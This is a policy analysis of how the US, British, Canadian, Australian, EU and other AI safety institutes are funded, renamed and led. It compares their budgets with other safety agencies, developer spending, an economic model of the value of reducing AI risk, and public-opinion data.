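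Even a reliable yearly figure for the AI Office would not be comparable with a testing institute's budget, because enforcing the AI Act takes lawyers and case officers as well as people who can test models. The office, which is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, also draws up codes of practice and evaluates general-purpose models for systemic risk. In September 2024, more than three months after it opened, it still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The British taskforce had recruited well-known researchers in less time, so the EU had not yet bought much of the expertise an institute needs.

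Even so, people who want binding rules might reasonably prefer a modestly funded enforcer to a generously funded institute that depends on companies' goodwill.

### Japan, France and South Korea

Japan and France had not announced budgets for their institutes by September 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy. Both countries placed the work inside existing organisations, which may be why a separate figure was hard to find. Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, and focuses on how to design and carry out evaluations. In France, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE run an evaluation centre that develops new tests and organises regular rounds of testing. The host organisations may pay for some staff and equipment from their own budgets.

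South Korea was still planning its institute at that time. It has since opened one.

### Why the sums are hard to compare

| Body | Host | Published sum | Period | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Government of Canada |
| Canada's institute, expansion | The same department | C$50 million | No period given | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
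| Australia's institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.8 million, then A$7.9 million a year | 2025–26 to 2028–29, then ongoing | Australian Government |
| Singapore's institute | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50 million | Grant made in 2022, perhaps for five years | Centre for Future Generations |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5 million | No period given | Centre for Future Generations |
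| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None announced by September 2024 | | Center for AI Policy |
| France's evaluation centre | Inria and LNE | None announced by September 2024 | | Center for AI Policy |

Only the Canadian and Australian sums in the table come directly from governments. The others are second-hand and more than two years old, so the EU and Singapore may be spending quite different amounts now.

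Comparisons of these countries' spending also mix multi-year totals with yearly budgets. The ADM+S Centre contrasts about A$460 million for Britain with A$11 million a year for Singapore, which makes Britain's institute look 42 times as well funded. But the British sum covers four years, so Britain's yearly budget is about ten times Singapore's. Dudley-Nicholson puts Australia's four-year total of A$29.9 million next to a British budget of A$120 million a year. A reader could conclude that Britain spends four times as much as Australia, but the yearly figures show that it spends about 16 times as much.

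An institute's budget also may not cover everything it uses. In Australia, the department had begun some of the risk monitoring and international work before the institute opened. Its information technology division is helping to buy the institute's systems, and a separate National AI Centre passes the institute's advice on to businesses and the public. Canada's institute draws on the expertise of the National Research Council. An institute that had to hire and house all these people itself would need a bigger budget to do the same work.

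Money also moves between countries. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its institute would contribute C$1 million, through CIFAR, to research on AI alignment led by the UK institute. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Adding the full cost of that research to Canada's C$50 million would count the C$1 million twice. The amount is small, but national totals will be harder to separate if joint projects like this become common.

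The largest omission is money that governments spend on AI safety outside their institutes. In September 2026 Canada put C$150 million into LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build a new, safer kind of AI model, and Germany added €100 million, according to *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026). Canada's contribution is three times what it originally gave its own institute for five years. The grant doesn't add to the institute's funding, and LawZero's work is very different from testing other companies' models. But the institute's budget alone badly understates what the Canadian government is prepared to spend on making AI safer.

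## What was cut, renamed or redirected?

There is no sign that the American or British government cut its institute's budget when it took "safety" out of the name, but both governments changed their institute's purpose. The US center has also lost staff, had three leaders in four months, stopped publishing most of its test results and come under closer White House control. People often call all of these changes "cuts", including the loss of independence, which is not a budget cut.

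### Dismissals at NIST in 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. She had worked in Joe Biden's White House, so her departure was fairly ordinary after a change of administration.

That month, news outlets reported that NIST would dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with less job protection than other federal staff. The institute was barely a year old, so a large share of its staff were at risk. In early March, NIST dismissed only 73 people. There seems to be no official count of how many of them worked at the institute, so the dismissals alone don't establish whether the institute shrank.

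NIST's accounts for 2025 don't settle the matter, because the shortfall in AI staffing that year covers the whole agency and could have come from slow hiring as easily as from departures. The Associated Press story on ABC News mentions departures from the center but gives no number. The center kept some of its best-known people. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in mid-2026, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety, and many people thought the center had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

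Congress gave the center about $10 million each year throughout this period, so a smaller appropriation can't explain the departures. The center may even have had more to spend in 2026 than before, though some of the money was a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it was a loan. Transformer puts the center's funding that year at about $15 million, which includes money from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their computer systems.

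### What the American renaming changed

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd criticism of the institute, which had never had the power to regulate anyone.

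The center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to help guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. His statement was about national security and American competitiveness, whereas five months earlier pollsters had described the institute to the public as protecting national security, public safety and individual rights.

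The center's later publications reflect the change. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model was the most capable from China when it was released but behind the leading American ones. The cyber results are relevant to safety, but the mathematics and software results mostly show which country is ahead.

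Testing of American models continued and probably grew. In May 2026 the center announced new agreements that let it examine models before their release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) treated this as a turn towards safety. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST. The 2025 renaming therefore narrowed the center's purpose, but its budget stayed flat and its main activity continued.

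The second renaming probably means much less than the first. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". Within two weeks news reports were calling the center by its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The timing suggests that the center changed its name only to match the new vocabulary. The House bill to make the center permanent would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call.

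### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the AI researcher Collin Burns became the center's director, but he held the post for only four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and that the defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk.

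The dismissal is fairly strong evidence that the White House was prepared to overrule the Commerce Department about who ran the center. Burns's past employment at Anthropic was on record before the appointment. A government could reasonably worry about putting someone in charge of testing a former employer's products, but the usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to keep the person out of decisions about that company.

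The department then chose Chris Fall, a former acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, who resigned on 20 July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason. According to Executive Gov, a department official told reporters that everyone had understood the appointment to be interim from the start. In April, however, the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, which is unusual for an interim appointment. Some press reports described the resignation as another removal by the White House.

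Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only in June, took over as acting head of the center while still running the agency. The department said in July that it would name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by early November. An organisation without a permanent director can keep testing models, but it has no senior person whose only job is to defend its work inside government.

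### The halt in published evaluations

In early June 2026, administration officials told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, describes this as a pause while the government carried out a new executive order. The center was to keep testing models and sharing the results within government.

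Trump had signed that order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo.

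Officials worried that people could use new models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and a detailed report on a model's abilities could help an attacker choose which model to use. That is a good reason to leave out details or delay a report, but not to withhold every report. The center had already been publishing cyber evaluations without apparent harm.

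*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, shows that the Republican senator had objected by the end of June, earlier than the August date the Associated Press gives for the questions from Congress. Budd supported the NSA's role and wanted the agency and the center to work together. He argued that publishing results helps outside researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, in which the center had found serious security flaws.

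The August letter came from Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Khanna pointed out that, under the administration's own AI plan, the center was supposed to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points and, where appropriate, publish the results. The center's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly left that subject out. He asked Lutnick to explain, by 1 September, the halt and the loss of two directors.

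The halt was never total. On 23 July the British and American bodies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint test of a model that Moonshot had released a week earlier. The testers had models attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

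On 24 November the center also released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains by using a model.) So the center can still publish testing advice and sometimes results for a Chinese model. Neither includes what the center found in American companies' unreleased models, though testing those models is closest to what Americans ask for in polls.

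In May the Commerce Department also removed a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. Later in the year the White House's cyber office refused to release key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, even though it had reached an agreement in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

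None of this would show up in a budget, because the center could spend the same $10 million on the same tests and be much less useful to the public. In its April budget request, about two months before officials ordered the halt, NIST used the number of published evaluations to show what the center's funding would produce.

### Reporting to the White House

Two accounts of the center's new relationship with the White House differ in detail. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information of a plan for three senior officials to move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The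 informal arrangement may be a partial version of that plan or a looser replacement for it.

The change was already under way. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns was removed.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the AI industry. There is some evidence of suppression, because Cairncross was one of the officials who told the center to stop publishing. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but the center has published so few results that outsiders would have trouble noticing.

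Other people think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Its low standing was clear in June 2026, when the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. The center seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, but its findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders, according to Transformer. A White House official gave The Information a similar reason for the center's move, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where decisions are made.

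There is less evidence for the hope that the move will bring the center more money. In April, six months before the reported move, the administration asked Congress to more than double the center's budget, so the move can't have caused the request. But Kratsios has told Congress that the center could use more resources, and having him as a manager might help it get them.

Both readings can be true, because the center could gain influence over decisions about AI models while losing the freedom to publish findings that embarrass the president or a company he favours. The center was also already less independent than the Associated Press's description of it as "an independent division" suggests. It has always answered to a commerce secretary whom the president appoints, and no law protects its director or its right to publish. Making the center permanent in law would give it some protection.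 The House bill would also order a study of moving it out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War (the renamed Defense Department).

### Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the British institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also announced a new team, shared with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI.

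Excluding bias narrowed the institute's stated scope, since its founding plans had included tests for effects on society. The exclusion may have removed little actual work. Critics had already complained that the early institutes neglected fairness and bias, and Kyle said that the institute's work would not change.

The institute kept a much broader range of work than its new name implies. Later in 2025 it was leading an international research programme on alignment and funding studies of human oversight through its Challenge Fund, neither of which is security in the ordinary sense. Its leadership did move closer to the security services in September 2025, when a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director.

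Unlike its American counterpart, the British institute, UK AISI, kept publishing tests of individual models. In mid-2026 it released results on the cyber abilities of two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models also list weaknesses found by UK AISI. They list none found by the US center, although the center may have reported some privately.

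There is no sign that the British institute's budget was cut when "safety" was dropped from its name, but without an official figure for 2024–25, nobody outside government can rule out a small cut. The institute's purpose changed modestly, while its budget was roughly steady and is now due to rise.

Britain has also brought its institute closer to the head of government, moving it into the prime minister's office when Andy Burnham's government broke up DSIT in 2026. This was a more formal change than anything the Associated Press described in Washington. A prime minister who dislikes a finding can now reach the people who produced it more directly, but there are no reports so far of a British order to stop publishing.

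### Did other countries do the same?

Canada has not followed the American and British example. Its institute still has "Safety" in its name and studies some of the everyday harms that Britain set aside. In 2026 the government promised it more money in a strategy meant mainly to get more businesses to use AI, but kept safety as an aim. This fits the prediction Iyer reported in 2024 that later institutes might promote the benefits of AI alongside safety.

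Australia is the closest parallel, although the change there came before the institute existed. In November 2025, nine months after Britain dropped the name "AI Safety Institute", the Australian government announced an institute with no legal powers instead of the body that had been expected to draft mandatory rules. The government set aside new money for AI safety but postponed the rules.

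## Are these budgets small, and compared with what?

The US center's $10 million a year is about 3 cents for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Britain plans to spend about $1.15 per resident on its institute. Both budgets are tiny compared with what safety regulators and AI companies spend, but a testing institute does a much narrower job than a regulator and doesn't have to build the models it tests.

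### The budgets on one scale

The table below gives one year's budget for each institute. The conversions use rounded exchange rates, populations and national output, so small differences between countries mean little. The table leaves out the EU's AI Office because the period covered by its €46.5 million is not stated.

| Institute and year | Yearly budget | In US dollars | Per resident | Per $1 million of national output |
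|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | $10 million | $10 million | 3 cents | $0.35 |
| United States, requested for 2027 | $27 million | $27 million | 8 cents | $0.93 |
| United Kingdom, 2026–27 | £60 million | $80 million | $1.15 | $20 |
| Canada, yearly average of the first C$50 million | C$10 million | $7 million | 17 cents | $3 |
| Australia, 2026–27 | A$10.5 million | $7 million | 26 cents | $4 |
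| Singapore, estimate | S$10 million | $8 million | $1.25 | $13 |

Singapore's figures are the least reliable, because they assume that a grant from 2022 covers exactly five years. Canada's figures leave out its second C$50 million.

The United States has the second-largest institute budget in dollars, slightly ahead of three much smaller countries, but by far the smallest relative to population or national output. Its budget is 0.000035 per cent of national output, and Britain's share is nearly 60 times as large.

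The Associated Press, in a story on ABC News, put the US budget at "about one-eighth" of Britain's. That is correct for the $10 million from Congress and Britain's planned £60 million. The fraction rises to about one-seventh with NIST's own figure of $11 million, and to nearly one-fifth with the $15 million that includes a temporary loan. Using the $10 million figure, Britain's planned budget is about 40 times as large per resident.

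Testing a model costs about the same in a country of 6 million people as in one of 340 million. An institute's total budget is therefore the better guide to what it can do, while spending per resident better reflects how much effort a country is making. The Center for AI Policy preferred to compare budgets with investment in AI, and pointed out that the United States invests far more in it than any other country with an institute. The American budget looks even smaller by that measure. But the British and American institutes test many of the same models, so the eight-to-one ratio between their total budgets is already a serious difference.

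### How other safety agencies compare

American safety agencies have budgets from about 15 to more than 300 times as large as the center's. Most also do things the center can't, such as licensing products, inspecting factories and punishing companies that break the rules.

| US body | Budget for 2026 | Multiple of the center's $10 million | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | $145 million | 15 | Investigates accidents and recommends changes |
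| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $971.5 million | 97 | Licenses and inspects nuclear plants and materials |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.26 billion | 126 | Sets vehicle standards, tests cars and funds state road-safety programmes |
| Food and Drug Administration, human drugs programme only | $2.5 billion | 250 | Approves medicines and monitors their safety |
| Federal Aviation Administration, operations other than air traffic control | About $3.4 billion | 340 | Inspects and certifies aircraft and airlines, among other work |

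The aviation figure needs the most care because it includes air traffic control. The House Appropriations Committee's *Transportation, Housing and Urban Development, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* lists $22.2 billion for the Federal Aviation Administration, including $10.3 billion for air traffic control. Controllers and safety inspectors share a $13.7 billion operations account, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *How Did Congress Treat the Trump Administration’s Major Transportation Budget Requests*. Subtracting air traffic control from that account leaves about $3.4 billion. That is the most that safety inspection could cost, and it probably covers much else. The 2026 law funds 54 additional safety inspectors, according to AAAE's *Airport Alert*, an airport executives' newsletter, compared with the 34 positions NIST wants to add to the AI center.

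Industry fees cover most of the cost of regulating nuclear power and medicines. By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget, excluding certain activities, from the companies it oversees. Its *fee schedules fee recovery for fiscal year 2026* (2026) sets out how it will collect $818.8 million, with $188.2 million coming from charges for specific services such as licence reviews and $630.6 million from annual fees.

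Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. In 2026 they and other fee-payers provide $1.8 billion of the $2.5 billion for the human drugs programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Congress designed the drug fees to add to its own funding, not replace it. Across the whole agency, fees grew by 32 per cent between 2021 and 2026, while congressional funding grew by 4 per cent. Fees can let an agency grow when Congress will not spend more, but they also make it depend on the industry it regulates.

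The difference is large even without the fees. Taxpayers contribute 15 times as much to the nuclear regulator (about $153 million) and 68 times as much to the human drugs programme (about $685 million) as they do to the AI center.

Ten million dollars would also buy little expert time at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rates. The commission charges $337 for an hour of a specialist's work, including support staff and other overheads, and expects 1,481 productive hours a year from each specialist, so $10 million would pay for about 20 specialists for a year. The commission has nearly 1,600 people doing this kind of work, out of the 2,792 full-time staff planned in its *Congressional Budget Justification*.

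The National Transportation Safety Board is probably the fairest comparison in the table. Like an AI institute, it produces expert findings that other bodies may ignore, and it can't impose rules. Its $145 million budget is about 15 times the US center's but less than twice the British institute's, so of the two, only the British institute is funded on roughly the scale of a specialist investigative agency.

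### How much developers spend

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about 3,400 times the US center's yearly budget, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19 billion of that went to research and development and nearly $6 billion to sales and marketing, according to a Chinese account of the same figures, 金融界's *IPO前“烧钱”不停，曝OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI's research and development spending exceeds the US center's annual budget in less than five hours and the British institute's in about a day and a half.

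OpenAI's total spending is a poor guide to what testing should cost, because much of it pays for computing, salaries and data centers that a tester doesn't need. The comparison does show that OpenAI could easily afford to pay for tests, since a $100 million testing programme would equal 0.3 per cent of what it spent in 2025. It also matters for hiring, because an institute has to recruit from the same small group of experts as companies with thousands of times its budget.

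Company spending is also growing, while the center's budget is flat. OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

### How much would reducing the risk be worth?

Comparisons with other budgets can't establish how much a country should spend, because those budgets may be too high or too low. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts instead from the value of the lives at risk. His short calculation values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or $5,000 a year over 20 years. That is nearly 6 per cent of US output per person, which is about $85,000 a year, though Jones uses a round figure of 5 per cent.

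Jones compares this seemingly enormous result with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Jones argues that people have accepted losses on this scale to avoid a smaller risk of death, but doesn't argue that 4 per cent was the right amount.

The short calculation assumes that money can remove the whole risk. Jones's fuller model drops that assumption. In it, a typical person divides their income between consumption and efforts to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. If *s* is the best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, then:

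*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value, so doubling a budget would cut the risk by roughly 1 per cent of its original size. The risk is again 1 per cent. The value of life is 180, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The product of the three is 0.018, so the person should spend a little under 1.8 per cent of income.

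That is a rough lower figure. Jones then adds diminishing returns and solves the model properly. In the main case, Jones assumes that half of the risk cannot be removed however much is spent, and that spending a year's national output would remove half of the remainder. Even with these limits, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran the model ten million times with different ones. The risk varied between 0 and 2 per cent and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. Spending at least 1 per cent of output was best in 65 per cent of the runs, and the average best share was 8.1 per cent. These figures leave out the welfare of future generations, and counting it would raise them.

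### What drives Jones's result

Halving the assumed risk to 0.5 per cent reduces the best amount to spend from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent of output, and halving the assumed value of a life has the same effect. The best amount falls to zero if the risk is only 0.1 per cent, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the main case, because even the first dollar would do more good as ordinary consumption.

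In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero. It was between zero and 1 per cent of output in fewer than 2 per cent of runs, so a small effort was almost never the best choice. People who accept the model's structure should either support spending a great deal on reducing the risk, or argue that the risk is very low or that the available methods hardly work.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption about how well the methods work. Jones had no measurements of how much safety a dollar buys, so the simulations treat every level of effectiveness from useless to almost complete as equally likely. The 65 per cent is therefore a share of assumed cases, not the probability that the spending would be worthwhile. The risk is also uncertain, although Jones's 1 per cent is lower than many experts' estimates. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate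 was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

Jones has also softened the wording of the conclusion. An early draft called spending at least 1 per cent of output "optimal" in most cases. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the version published as a book chapter, concludes that such spending "can be justified".

One per cent of American output is about $290 billion a year, or 29,000 times what the US center receives. That sum would have to cover everything that reduces the risk, including safety research inside companies, computer security, defences against engineered diseases and enforcing any rules. Jones doesn't divide it among these uses, so the model doesn't provide a target for an institute's budget. Testing might deserve only a small part, particularly since a test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result.

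Jones's work makes it hard to argue that AI safety as a whole is worth at most a few million dollars a year. Defenders of the present budgets must instead base their case on what testing institutes can usefully do with the money.

### The case that the budgets are large enough

Testing is cheap compared with regulation. An institute without legal powers doesn't need a network of inspectors or lawyers to take companies to court, and it can borrow methods and software from other institutes. By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations on about $10 million a year. Even if it had spent all its money on them, the average cost would have been well under $1 million.

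A shortage of staff is a second reason for caution. NIST left about a quarter of its 2025 AI money uncommitted, and Canada's institute has also been slow to award its research money. If an institute can't match company salaries or hire quickly, a bigger budget may go unspent. Even the sponsor in Congress of the bill to expand the center admitted that nobody yet knows how much money it needs.

Governments could also make developers pay for safety testing. Drug companies run and finance the trials of their own medicines, and the Food and Drug Administration checks the results. A similar rule for AI would put most of the cost on companies that can afford it, and taxpayers would need to fund only the checking. Jones also raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

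This last argument is a good reason to change who pays, but it only weakly supports keeping the institutes small. Companies pay for drug trials, yet the human drugs programme costs $2.5 billion a year, because checking a company's evidence takes many experts. No American or British law requires frontier developers to pay for independent tests, so the institutes can't rely on that money yet.

### Work the institutes have left undone

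The clearest evidence that the US center could use more money is in NIST's own plans. NIST expects the requested increase to let the center publish twice as many evaluations of frontier models in 2027. Agencies have an interest in claiming they need more money, but the administration proposed this increase alongside cuts to most of the rest of NIST.

Britain's experience suggests that the work could use far more than $10 million. The UK institute has about eight times the American budget, yet it warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do in a cyberattack. The low cost of the American evaluations may therefore be partly a weakness, if the center could not afford to test the models thoroughly enough.

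Opponents of mandatory testing often argue that the methods aren't good enough yet. Improving those methods is one of the institute's main jobs, so a small budget can prolong the problem that opponents give as a reason to wait. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stronger AI rules, made this point in 2024 and also complained that the institute was working in a leaky building.

Some necessary work doesn't seem to be assigned to anyone, such as checking whether AI companies keep to the voluntary safety measures they agreed to in September 2026. The Trump administration hasn't explained how it will do this, according to ABC News. The center would be an obvious choice, though it would need more staff. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

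The halt in published evaluations and the lack of a permanent director are not evidence of a small budget, because more money would not have solved either problem.

The shortage of experts is a reason to raise the budget in steps, but it doesn't justify leaving it at $10 million, since Britain has hired more than 100 technical staff while paying less than private companies do. NIST's request already allows for slow hiring. The evidence supports an increase to about $27 million now and more as the center hires, but it is much weaker for an immediate increase to the $100 million that some members of Congress have discussed.

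## Did voters press for more spending?

Most Americans want more AI regulation, but there is little sign that they pressed Congress for a bigger testing institute. Navigator Research found that in December 2025 only 7 per cent put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. That share had tripled by October 2026, but by then Congress had settled every full-year budget the US center has had. Politicians could leave the center's budget at $10 million with little political risk.

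### The thermostatic model

Political scientists often explain the link between opinion and budgets with a comparison to heating. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting, and stops when the room warms up. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that the public behaves in the same way towards government spending:

R = P* − P

*P\** is the level of policy that people prefer and *P* is the level they have. *R*, the relative preference, is how much more they want. If the government spends more and *P\** stays the same, *R* falls.

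The figures below are invented, and are based on a typical voter who would like the US center to have $50 million a year. Hardly anyone has such a figure in mind, and Wlezien thought it close to absurd to suppose that people do, but the model works as long as some people want more spending than others.

| Situation | Preferred budget (P*) | Actual budget (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
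| The center has $10 million | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| Congress raises it to $27 million | $50 million | $27 million | $23 million |
| Congress raises it, but an AI incident alarms the public | $80 million | $27 million | $53 million |
| Congress raises it and nobody notices | $50 million | $27 million, though people still assume $10 million | $40 million, as far as a poll can tell |

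In the third row, people want a bigger increase than they did at the start, even though the budget has nearly tripled. Growing demand therefore doesn't prove that a government has done nothing. In the last row, demand doesn't respond to changes in the budget, so politicians get no credit for raising it and wouldn't be blamed for cutting it.

### When the model fits

Wlezien tested the model on American surveys that have asked since 1973 whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on areas such as defence, education and health. Net support for more spending is the "too little" share minus the "too much" share. Wlezien compared yearly changes in net support with changes in the money Congress appropriated, adjusted for inflation.

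The model worked very well for defence. Between 1977 and 1991, each 1 per cent increase in defence appropriations lowered net support for more defence spending by about 2.7 points, after allowing for changes in how Americans felt about the Soviet Union. When net dislike of the Soviet Union rose by 10 points, net support for defence spending rose by 6 to 7 points that year and another 6 the next. Fifteen years is a short series, but the result barely changed when Wlezien left out the two years with the biggest increases.

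The public was much less attentive to social programmes. Support for spending on cities, education, the environment and health did not reliably respond to how much Congress gave each area, though welfare was a partial exception. People responded to the total for all five areas, but only by about 0.2 points for each 1 per cent change. Wlezien attributes this to a scarcity of news about individual programmes, which left people with only a general impression of whether social spending was going up or down.

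The model also worked less well for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, which Wlezien thought mattered less to the public. The model depends on an issue being salient, meaning that people care about it compared with other issues. If Americans took little notice of the multibillion-dollar budget for space exploration, they are unlikely to follow the $10 million budget of an AI testing center.

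Public opinion may also affect budgets. Wlezien cites earlier studies that found it does, including one of the defence build-up under Ronald Reagan, but argues that the response is only partial. Opinion drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and a liberal one through the 1980s. It would have settled much sooner if politicians had followed it closely.

The two reactions depend on each other. Politicians have little reason to give people what they want if nobody will notice. *Degrees of Democracy*, a later book by Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, adds that an unresponsive public's preferences would be of little use even to politicians who sincerely wanted to follow them.

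### The question pollsters have not asked

To apply the model to AI safety, researchers would need several years of answers to a survey question on whether the government spends too little, about the right amount or too much on it. No such series seems to exist. In October 2026 The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked registered voters about government spending on defence, veterans, education, the environment and foreign aid, but not on AI.

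The usual polls on AI rules can't show whether voters want more spending, because they measure something closer to *P\** (the level people want) than to *R* (whether they want more or less than the current level). Someone who supports safety testing wants the government to do some of it, but may think $10 million is too little or plenty. So 80 per cent of voters could support testing without any of them wanting a bigger budget.

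The nearest substitute for a question about spending is one about regulation in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Sixty-five per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 per cent about the right amount and 8 per cent too much. Subtracting "too much" from "too little", as Wlezien does, gives net support of 57 points. The "too little" share was 77 per cent among Democrats, 72 per cent among independents and 53 per cent among Republicans. Even among the few people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 per cent chose "too little".

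Americans want more AI regulation than they have, but the center can't regulate. Congress could satisfy many of them with a law that gave the center no money, and even tripling the center's budget might not satisfy them. A single survey also can't show whether demand changes in response to what the government does.

Navigator asked similar questions in December 2025 and October 2026. The share of people who wanted more regulation of AI rose 6 points to 66 per cent, while 12 per cent wanted less in October 2026. In the model's terms, public demand for regulation grew faster than government action. That is plausible, since Washington had responded to a summer of AI incidents mainly with voluntary measures.

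In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64 per cent of likely voters in September said the government needs to regulate AI, up from 61 per cent in March, a rise within the margin of error. The wording of the question matters more, because Rasmussen didn't ask whether voters want more regulation than they already have. People could go on giving the same answer after Congress had passed a very strict law.

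### How AI ranked among voters' priorities

Few comparable rankings exist for 2023 and 2024, but AI probably ranked no higher then than at the end of 2025, when Navigator put it at 7 per cent. General unease about AI had hardly changed since the summer of 2023, and people had few new reasons to rank it above their other worries.

In 2026, the share naming AI as a top-five priority rose from 11 per cent in August to 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. No other issue Navigator tested grew as much during the year. By October AI was level with crime and taxes, but still far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and health care (41 per cent). Someone can also list AI as their fifth priority and never think about it when voting.

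*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll, in which AI came last of 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Bores had good reason to want AI to look important to voters, which makes the last place more believable. Half of the same voters thought AI was moving too fast. Many people will express worry about AI when a pollster raises the subject but still rank many other issues above it.

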